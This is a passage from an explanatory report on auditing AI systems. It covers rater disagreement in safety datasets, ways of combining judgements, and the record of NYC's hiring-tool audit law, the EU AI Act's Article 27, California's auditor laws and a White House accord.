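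Alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Among Korean raters, it was above 0.9 on English prompts but only about 0.5 on Korean ones. Language may not explain this gap, because different people rated the two sets. Nine raters supplied by a vendor rated the English prompts, and nine of the project's research partners, mostly graduate students, rated the Korean ones.

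These figures measure agreement among people from the same place. Three Singaporeans who always agree with each other may still disagree with three Koreans, or with most other Singaporeans.

Rastogi and colleagues compared groups by dividing the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for the youngest Black raters, so both groups agreed more among themselves than with outsiders. But agreement across all the raters was low (alpha was 0.24), so even members of the most cohesive group probably disagreed with each other often.

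### Where background explained little

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated 150 requests to an AI system, most of them borderline, on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27.3%.

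Li and colleagues reply that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation in ratings was between requests rather than between people. They also found that adding traits improved their models' fit. Both points are reasonable, but an auditor who knew only someone's age, politics and education would still predict that person's ratings badly.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) estimated only how much raters' backgrounds could explain why some are consistently stricter than others. From 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. Demographics explained about 5% of the difference in strictness on average, and so did cultural zone, a grouping of countries based partly on surveys of values. This is a share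 of the differences between raters, so it can't be compared directly with the 2.3% in *PluriHarms*, which is a share of all variation in ratings.

Even so, Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the items would probably pass as safe if the raters did not adequately represent different cultures. The datasets include many items chosen to be provocative or borderline, so the share is probably lower for everyday chatbot answers. The researchers also had to infer culture from the country where someone was born or lived, which hides differences within countries.

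Raters' backgrounds may matter only for certain content. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examines datasets of harmful language. In the two that the researchers analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. In one of them, though, hateful words influenced older people's ratings more than younger people's. The statistical method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some weak ones.

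### Members of the public as auditors

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues recruited 110 people online for *Beyond Bias Detection* (2026) and gave them short descriptions of AI systems that governments might use. Each person rated how risky a mistake would be, from 1 to 5, in up to three of 13 scenarios. The average rating was 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy production.

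Gender, age, income, education and minority status did not significantly predict these ratings, and neither did the personal values the researchers measured. Still, about 37% of the variation came from some people consistently giving higher ratings than others.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that public participation should focus on deliberation about particular systems rather than on demographic representation. Their study supports this only weakly. Participants worked alone, so the study did not test deliberation. It could also have missed sizeable differences between groups because some groups were small. The demographic breakdown of 130 respondents lists five immigrants or refugees and 14 people with disabilities. Everyone had passed a screening on AI bias and seen sample answers from a fictional social worker, which may have made their views more alike. Few had a personal stake in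 the scenarios, and someone whose own visa depended on the fraud detector might have rated it differently.

On average, participants named 52% of the groups that the researchers expected each system to harm. They usually recognised risks linked to race or national origin but often overlooked parents and older or younger people. Some also named veterans, whom the researchers had not listed for any scenario. The researchers counted this as a false positive, but their list was a judgement, and a participant could have thought of a harm that the researchers had missed.

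Sometimes a panel agrees only because all its members have missed a fault. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine for Wikipedia. For the query "famous doctor", its AI-based ranking got a perfect score on a standard relevance measure. Participants noticed that the results were mostly European men, which the measure did not capture.

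The researchers then planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to an unrelated biography, which raised it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. Earlier tasks had given participants reason to trust the ranking, and they initially accepted the results. They became suspicious only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely.

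The workshops involved 21 volunteers recruited around a university campus, so they can't show how often people would miss such a trick. The researchers also did not compare participants by background. An auditor could still copy the method and plant a few known faults before relying on a panel's finding that nothing is wrong.

Some tools let users audit a system without attending a workshop. Rezk and colleagues describe WeAudit, which guides people through documenting harms they see in AI-generated images and produces reports for developers. Jackson and colleagues mention IndieLabel, which helps users look for bias and write audit reports for decision-makers. Such tools could collect examples and reasons from far more people than a workshop can. However, users decide whether to file a report, so a fault with more reports is not necessarily more common.

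### Error, knowledge or values

Suppose a housing clerk thinks a delay in repairing damp was harmless and a tenant thinks it was harmful. The clerk may have misread the dates and thought the tenant waited two days instead of two weeks. The tenant may know that a child with asthma sleeps in the room. Or they may agree on these facts and still disagree about whether two weeks is too long when the council has few repair crews.

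| Cause of disagreement | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error or inattention | Show some outputs twice, and include a few with known answers | Clarify the task, ask again, or exclude careless raters |
| Different knowledge | Ask what each person knows, then give everyone the same verified facts and ask again | Correct the record and use the informed ratings |
| Different values | Ask for reasons once people have the same facts | Report the split and state who decides |

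Rater error is usually the easiest cause of disagreement to find, so it makes sense to check for it first. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Neither habit proves carelessness, since a person may read quickly or sincerely think that every conversation is safe. The checks removed 14 of the 61 men and only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, but if some of the removed raters were sincere, removing them changed the balance of opinion. An auditor should therefore set exclusion rules before seeing how people rated the conversations, and report how many people were removed from each group.

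Showing someone the same output again a few days later is a more direct test. If careful people often contradict themselves, the question may be unclear. "Is this harmful?" can mean harmful to the rater or to someone else, so Rastogi and colleagues asked about each. The gap between Black and white raters was smaller when they judged how harmful others would find an image, with a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.57. If the question is vague, an auditor could mistake different interpretations of it for disagreement about harm.

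Disagreements that come from differences in knowledge need another approach. Packing an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in most countries but illegal in Singapore. A hundred raters who don't know this could all wrongly approve a chatbot's advice to pack one for a trip there. An "unsure" option lets raters admit that they lack the context, and a comment box lets them explain what they know. The auditor can check the facts they mention and then show them to everyone.

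People may also change their ratings simply because someone asked them to reconsider. To separate this from the effect of learning the facts, the auditor can give the facts to a random half of the raters and ask everyone to rate the output again. If only the half that received the facts changes its ratings, missing knowledge probably caused much of the disagreement.

Any disagreement that remains is likely to be about values, although there may still be a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. For example, it is a fact that "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral" in Chinese, but whether a chatbot should warn every user about this, including those whose families don't care, is a question of values. Training raters to follow a written policy would make them agree more, but they would then be judging whether the chatbot broke the policy rather than whether it did harm.

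The experts in *DICES Dataset* may have differed from the majority because they spotted dangers that others overlooked, or because they applied stricter standards. Aroyo and colleagues say that distinguishing sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

### A majority vote that hides a minority

Suppose 100 careful raters have the same facts about an output. Group A has 80 members and group B has 20. In group A, 10% call the output harmful, and in group B, 70% do:

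(80 × 10%) + (20 × 70%) = 8 + 14 = 22.

Only 22% of assessors call the output harmful, so it passes a majority vote. It would pass even if everyone in group B objected, because the total would be only 28%. The percentage also depends on whom the auditor recruited. If the auditor had recruited 50 people from each group and the same share of each group objected, 40% would call the output harmful.

A small panel would probably miss the problem too. If the auditor drew five people at random from a large population with these views, a majority would call the output harmful only about 7% of the time. If the auditor drew all five from group B, the figure would be about 84%.

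The 70% is uncertain, however, because it comes from only 20 people. The 95% interval for 14 out of 20 is roughly 48% to 85%, compared with about 5% to 18% for 8 out of 80. The two groups almost certainly differ, but the auditor can't be confident that most of the people group B represents find the output harmful. With 140 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. These intervals account only for chance in who was selected, so they would not correct the bias if, for instance, all 20 members of group B came from the same campaign group.

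The example exaggerates the gap to make the arithmetic clear. Average differences between groups in the rating studies are far smaller, so an auditor should not expect a split this large on most outputs.

### Ways to combine judgements

The same 100 ratings can lead to different conclusions:

| Method | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The output passes, with 22% calling it harmful |
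| Separate results by group | 10% in group A and 70% in group B, with no verdict |
| A 50% threshold for each group | The output fails because of group B |
| Weighting by exposure, if group B bears 60% of the harm | The output narrowly passes, with 46% calling it harmful |
| Deliberation | It depends on whether anyone changes their mind |
| Majority vote with a published minority opinion | The output passes, with group B's objections attached |

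A majority vote counts every assessor equally and is easy to explain. It works well when assessors make independent mistakes, because these tend to cancel out. But it works badly when a harm falls mainly on a small group, because the group's members can't win the vote without help from others.

Reporting results separately for each group of assessors shows where the groups disagree without requiring a single verdict. But someone still has to decide what to do about the output, and the auditor has considerable influence over which disagreements appear by choosing the groups. Splitting results by ethnicity, for example, may miss a difference between wheelchair users and other people. If a group has only two or three members, publishing its result could also reveal how each of them voted.

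With a threshold for each group, an output fails if more than half of any group calls it harmful. This protects small groups but produces false alarms when there are many groups. Suppose 40% of the people in every group find an output harmful. A random sample of 20 people from one group then has about a 13% chance of containing a majority who find it harmful. Across 30 such samples, about four would cross the threshold by chance.

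Thresholds also give each group a veto. If one group objects to any mention of contraception, a chatbot could no longer answer ordinary medical questions about it. It is safer to treat a crossed threshold as a reason to investigate. In the example, the auditor could recruit more people from group B and ask them what harm they expect. A specific injury to members of the group would justify stronger action than dislike of what other people read.

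Weighting by exposure gives more influence to the people who would suffer the harm. If group B bears 60% of it, the weighted result is

(0.4 × 10%) + (0.6 × 70%) = 46%.

This fits the idea that those who bear a risk have a special claim to judge it. But the weights may be harder to defend than the ratings. In this example the output fails once group B's share exceeds two-thirds, so a modest change in the exposure estimate could reverse the verdict. The auditor also has to decide whether one severe injury counts for more than a hundred minor delays, which is another value judgement. The result is also less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 58%, because 20 people now determine most of it.

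Deliberation can bring out facts and reasons that a vote leaves out. After hearing from group B, some members of group A may recognise a danger they had not considered. But assessors may also change their ratings because they are tired of arguing, and 20 people facing 80 may feel pressure to give in. The auditor can reduce this pressure by letting each group meet separately first and by collecting private ratings before and after the discussion. If members of group B change their ratings but can't say what persuaded them, they may have given in without being convinced. Discussion also takes time, so an auditor with thousands of outputs would have to reserve it for the most serious disagreements.

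A published minority opinion records what the objectors expect to happen and why. It is easy to produce, and later evidence may prove the objectors right. But it doesn't protect anyone by itself, since the organisation can publish the objection and release the product the next day. The objection has more influence if someone with authority has to answer it in writing.

### Do group results stereotype people?

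In the example, reporting that "group B finds this harmful" would misrepresent the six members of group B who did not call the output harmful and overlook the eight members of group A who did. Inferring what a person thinks from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Li and colleagues warn that findings like theirs could be misused to profile or stereotype individuals.

This is a good reason to avoid guessing someone's opinion from their background, especially given the small effects in the rating studies, but a weaker reason to stop reporting results by group. A figure of 70% already indicates that members disagree, and without it a reader would see only the 22%. The auditor can reduce the risk of stereotyping by reporting how many people in each group took each side, and their reasons. Grouping people by relevant experience may also help. For the housing office, comparing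 tenants who phone with tenants who write is probably more informative than comparing age groups.

Stereotyping is a greater danger when an auditor saves money by asking an AI model to answer as, say, a young South Asian woman. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small model from Google. Its ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.23 with those of the people it was imitating, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. This was better than the 0.02 without demographic information, but still poor. Saakyan and colleagues also found that newer methods did not make models reliable substitutes for raters from different cultures. The models were more useful for predicting which items people would disagree about, so an auditor could use one to decide which items to give to human raters.

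People's own earlier ratings are a better guide to their views than the average ratings of all raters. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 examples of one person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's other ratings. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with 25 points when the examples were averages for all raters. A chatbot could use such information to adapt some answers to the user. The housing office can't do the same with its repair queue, because moving one tenant up moves another down.

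The office could handle questions of evidence differently from questions of values. The surveyor can settle whether damp is dangerous to a child with asthma, since that depends on evidence, and a vote among tenants would add little. How long people should wait for less dangerous repairs is partly a matter of values. To address that question, the auditor could collect private ratings from tenants and clerks, show both groups how many crews are available, and ask again after a discussion. If most tenants who report by phone still object to a wait that the others accept, the auditor can give the council both figures and the tenants' reasons.

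## What laws and official schemes ask of auditors

The housing office's auditor was free to choose what to examine, whom to involve and how to report disagreement. When an auditor works under a law or an official scheme, the people who wrote it have already made some of these choices. Such laws and schemes can be compared by what the assessor examines, who may assess, whether affected people have a say, and what follows from a bad result.

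| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who may assess | Say for affected people | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool favours each sex and racial group | An auditor with no stake in the employer or vendor | Notice, and a right to request an alternative | The employer publishes the figures and may keep the tool |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Risks to fundamental rights in one particular use | The deployer itself | Optional | The deployer reports to a regulator |
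| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI systems and models, against published standards | Registered auditors and approved organisations | Working groups on the standards | Depends on other laws, since the framework is voluntary |
| White House accord | A developer's controls on risk | An outside auditor or evaluator | None specified | The company's own staff and board respond |

Of these, only the New York law has a record that researchers have studied.

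### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's council passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then wrote detailed rules, which took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

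The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The definition requires impartial judgement but no particular training. Because the employer normally hires the auditor, most of these audits are second-party audits under the definitions of Groves and colleagues, even though the law calls the auditor independent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

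Candidates have no part in the audit. They can request another selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

### The required calculation

For sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, the auditor computes an "impact ratio". This is the disparate impact ratio, with the group selected most often as the reference group. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, from which these rows come:

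| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The full example contains 23 ratios, and only the last one in the table is below the usual warning level of 0.80. But the rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could drop the only ratio that would raise a warning.

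The exclusion can reasonably be defended because selecting just one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90, so the figure is weak evidence of how the tool treats such applicants in general. An auditor could instead publish the ratio with a range of uncertainty, or combine several years of data. If auditors repeatedly leave the ratio out, people in the smallest groups never find out how the tool treats them.

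Some tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's, but the audit ratio would still be 1.00.

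The calculation also leaves out age and disability, which are grounds for discrimination claims under federal law. It doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so software that chose applicants at random would get excellent ratios. As Galdón-Clavell points out, the law covers the tool but not the rest of the hiring process, where the Barcelona audit found that many important decisions are made.

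A low ratio has no direct consequence under the law. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws. The penalties are for using a tool without an audit or failing to publish or notify. They are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

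### Few employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) tested what a job seeker could find five months after enforcement began. For the study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about the tools from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, the share with an audit report was also 5%.

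Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were using a tool the law covered, so this figure doesn't show what share of covered employers complied, though some people quote it that way. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have hidden the report on its site.

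The sample was also unusual because most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates or were well known for internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers had also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study, which probably raised the 5% figure.

The published results looked good, with nine of 386 impact ratios in 13 reports below 0.80. The paper elsewhere gives the share above that level as 96%, which others have repeated, but these counts put it at almost 98%. Auditors had omitted another 20% of ratios because the groups, mostly Indigenous, were too small.

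One possible explanation is that employers mostly use tools that treat groups similarly. Another is that employers with bad results kept them private. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and some said that many or even most tools on the market would have ratios below 0.80 for some group. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. The auditors' accounts make selective publication plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

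### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from 31 employers and vendors. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that nearly all ratios passed, because that figure is a share of ratios and this one is a share of audits. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit like the city's example had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, about 42% of audits would have at least one ratio that low. Low ratios probably cluster in certain audits, which would reduce that figure, and the second study covers many more audits. Still, a reader told that almost every ratio passed could easily miss that about half the audits contain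 a ratio below 0.80.

The low ratios came only from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not from those by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate under four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

The larger problem is missing information. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several this was true of most of them. The calculation simply leaves these people out. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all *x* unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the tool had assessed *a* known members of that group and selected *s* of them, the group's true selection rate would lie between

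*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, a selection rate 0.84 times that of white applicants. The example also includes 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. In the extreme case where all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. If they had the same racial mix as the other applicants, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77 if the tool had rejected all 38.

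In the published audits that gave enough detail, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many ratios were that low, but they do mean that many of the passing results depend on who chose to state their race and sex.

The data could also come mostly from employers other than the one that posted the audit. The rules let employers share an audit that pools results from many users of the same tool, so an employer that sets a high cut-off score can rely on figures from employers with lower cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different companies and could rarely tell how much of the data was the employer's own.

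An auditor may use test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did. In one audit, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Random scores give every group about the same chance of a high score, so the ratio was almost certain to be near 1.00, however the real tool would have scored applicants.

Auditors differed even in how they applied the formula. Under the rules, no ratio can exceed 1.00, because the reference group is the one with the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1.00, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference. Choosing a reference group with a lower rate raises every other group's ratio.

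Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to require a central public collection of audits in a standard format, with each audit stating the tool's version number and the dates of the data. They also want employers to keep old audits online, because several had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. These changes would help researchers more than job seekers, who would still have to work out what an impact ratio of 0.84 means for their own application.

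### Narrow scope, employers' discretion or weak enforcement

One explanation for why so few employers posted an audit is the definition of a covered tool. Under DCWP's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same software to score résumés. One gives the score 40% of the weight and gives an interview and a written test 30% each. The other gives all three equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, although the second could also reject many people because of the score.

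The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly says that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and candidates have no formal way under the law to challenge that decision. When Wright and colleagues followed up with the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law changed how that company hired, but a count of published audits would not show the change.

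In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

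DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. It has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better training and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

The review is strong evidence that DCWP checked published audits poorly, but weaker evidence about the larger group of employers that published nothing. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website still has to establish how much weight the employer gave the software. Tougher inspections alone would therefore not solve the problem created by the definition, and a wider definition would do little if complaints didn't reach DCWP.

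Some employers may also have judged it safer to break the law. At $1,500 a day, fines for a year without an audit could reach $547,500, but a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more. That calculation may have changed in 2026, when federal agencies began to abandon the guidelines behind the 0.80 threshold, although private claims remain possible.

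DCWP could find out which explanation matters most by asking a random sample of large employers to list their hiring tools and how much weight they give each tool's output. If many had a covered tool and no audit, better enforcement would help. If most used their tools in ways that fell just outside the law's definition, the council would have to change that definition.

The agency may soon be better able to try. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. If many more audits appear without any change in the definition, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem.

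### The EU's fundamental-rights impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act takes a wider view of what to examine. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must assess how that use could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Article 27 requires a description of six things:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
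- the kinds of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints

A tax authority filling in this form for a benefits model would have to consider more than error rates. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the question about complaints could have led officials to ask what happened to a family after a false accusation, and so to examine the rule that required repayment of a full year's allowance.

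But Article 27 makes the deployer responsible for the assessment and requires no outside assessor, so the tax authority would have been assessing itself. The article applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public job agency would therefore have to assess a high-risk recruitment system, while a private employer using the same system generally would not.

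The article doesn't require the deployer to consult anyone, including the people the assessment describes. A recital, which explains a law's purpose but isn't binding, says that deployers "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most deployers to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and allow six weeks for responses.

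Leaving participation optional can be defended on practical grounds. A small town could struggle to find suitable representatives for every system it buys, and compulsory consultation can easily lead to meetings that change nothing. The law could have addressed these problems by requiring consultation only for uses with the most serious consequences, such as stopping someone's benefits, or by asking deployers to explain why they consulted nobody.

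After completing the assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the deployer sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for these systems. The article sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the system. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not list Article 27 among the duties that carry EU-wide fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

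Outsiders would have trouble checking the deployer's answers. Hartmann and colleagues compare the AI Act with another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines and lets vetted researchers get access to data. The AI Act gives researchers and civil society no such access. Hartmann and colleagues want it to provide access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems, because self-assessment by the organisation that wants to use a system is a poor substitute for outside scrutiny.

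Nobody will be able to tell how well Article 27 works for some time. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed in May postponed them until 2 December 2027. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would rely on were late. Deployers can use the extra time to prepare, but the people these systems are used to assess in the meantime won't have the new protections.

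### California's register of auditors

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a way for approved bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI systems and models.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, it establishes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. Verification organisations will need suitable expertise and credible methods, and must remain independent of the companies they assess. The law also provides for working groups in which interested parties can help identify safety standards.

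California's laws address one gap in New York's law, under which anyone without a conflict of interest can call themselves an auditor. They don't create a general duty to have an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement but described California's laws as a step in the right direction.

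The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June, an earlier version that shows how lawmakers thought the assessments might work. That version had a minimum standard, for checking that a system complies with state law, and an advanced standard, for systems that do substantially better. Assessors applying the advanced standard would have examined a system in operation and considered its purpose, likely misuse and "affected populations". They could have taken the setting into account far more than New York's formula allows.

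The June bill would have given affected people a say in writing the standards, but not in individual audits. It would have created a seven-member commission with one representative of civil society, one of workers, two of businesses, an academic, the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. Lawmakers changed the bill before it passed, including the agency in charge, so these details show their thinking at the time but may not match the law in force.

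A voluntary scheme may still influence companies that don't volunteer. A hospital could require a certificate from every supplier, or an insurer could charge less to companies that have one. But the companies most confident of a good result will probably apply first, so early certificates may provide little information about the worst systems on the market. New York had a similar problem even though its audit was compulsory.

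### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors much sooner, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

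The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor can start by mapping a company's controls, but can't yet say whether those controls meet the minimum.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord asks developers to monitor risks and establish internal controls, and outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. If an assessor finds a problem, the company's internal team is supposed to deal with it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the response. The process gives the public no part in deciding which risks to examine.

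Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the largest risks, and still say it had kept its promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would benefit if accredited assessors were required. But the criticism is sound, as the different terms for embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI illustrate.

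Desai suggests that assessors meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before the work begins, and have their own work independently reviewed. Their reports would also state what they examined and what they left out. Stating this would take almost no effort and would help a deployer most. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know whether the assessor tested the chatbot's advice to patients or only the company's defences against hackers.

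### Do social harms belong in official AI risk work?

The schemes also reflect a dispute about which harms governments should care about. In the United States, much of the dispute concerns the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, and many audits and contracts refer to it. It treats unfair bias as a risk that organisations should manage, along with safety and security problems. It also recommends consulting affected communities during assessments "as necessary", and prioritising diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that handles AI risk.

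In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan's stated reasons were that government policy should not interfere with free speech and that AI bought by the federal government should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

The point about speech reflects a serious concern. If an official framework lists misinformation as a risk, someone has to decide what is false, and a developer hoping for government contracts may then train its chatbot to avoid lawful opinions that officials dislike. Supporters of the change can also argue that a technical standards body has no mandate to settle political disagreements about diversity or climate policy.

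Another reason some people want official tests to concentrate on a few dangers is that governments could then block models that fail. The California committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that proposes such a system for the most powerful models, with compulsory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. To justify stopping a product's release, a government needs a test with a fairly clear result and a sufficiently grave danger. Such a test would be hard to write for a chatbot's effect on trust in the news.

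The Center for Democracy and Technology warns, by contrast, that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". The health-care score that favoured white patients who were less sick would have passed all four of Amodei's tests. Companies are also unlikely to assess such harms on their own, since Reuel and colleagues found little detail in company reports on social impact.

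The word "misinformation" covers at least two kinds of case. The first is factual error. Metaxa's group could check chatbots' answers about abortion law against published statutes, and people on both sides of the abortion debate could agree on which were wrong. The second is a dispute about values, such as whether a chatbot should present one side of that debate more favourably. The free-speech objection is strong only in the second case, so NIST could drop the word and still tell organisations to check factual answers that people rely on.

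The same is true of diversity. Whom a company should recruit to its risk team is a separate question from whether its hiring software rejects qualified Black applicants more often than white ones. An auditor can measure the software's rejection rates without taking a view on who should be on the risk team. Discrimination law still applies, so removing both topics from official guidance because they are described in similar terms would leave employers with less help in finding problems for which they may be liable.

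A deployer can do little about the climate impact of how a developer trained its model, but a buyer can compare the energy that two products use if developers report it. Official guidance is one of the few things that encourages them to report it.

Much of the conflict would disappear if governments did not expect one assessment to cover everything. Specialists with access to a developer's models can test whether the models help someone attack a power grid, but they cannot easily discover that a housing office's clerks record each phone call in a single line. The deployer and people who know its work should assess such practices when it puts the system to use. A separate assessment for deployers would add costs, particularly for small ones, but it would not have to delay or weaken the tests for catastrophic risks.

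## From findings to changes in the system or its use

Most of these schemes end with a report to the public, a regulator or a board, and the organisation then decides how to respond. As Diakopoulos points out, an audit only produces information, which others have to understand and use. The housing office's auditor can help by writing each finding for the person who has to act on it.

### Writing a finding that someone can act on

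"The system may disadvantage some tenants" gives nobody anything to do. A more useful version, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | The software ranked 14 of 40 urgent phoned requests as non-urgent, but only 5 of 40 urgent written ones |
| Conditions | Version 3.2, requests from January to June |
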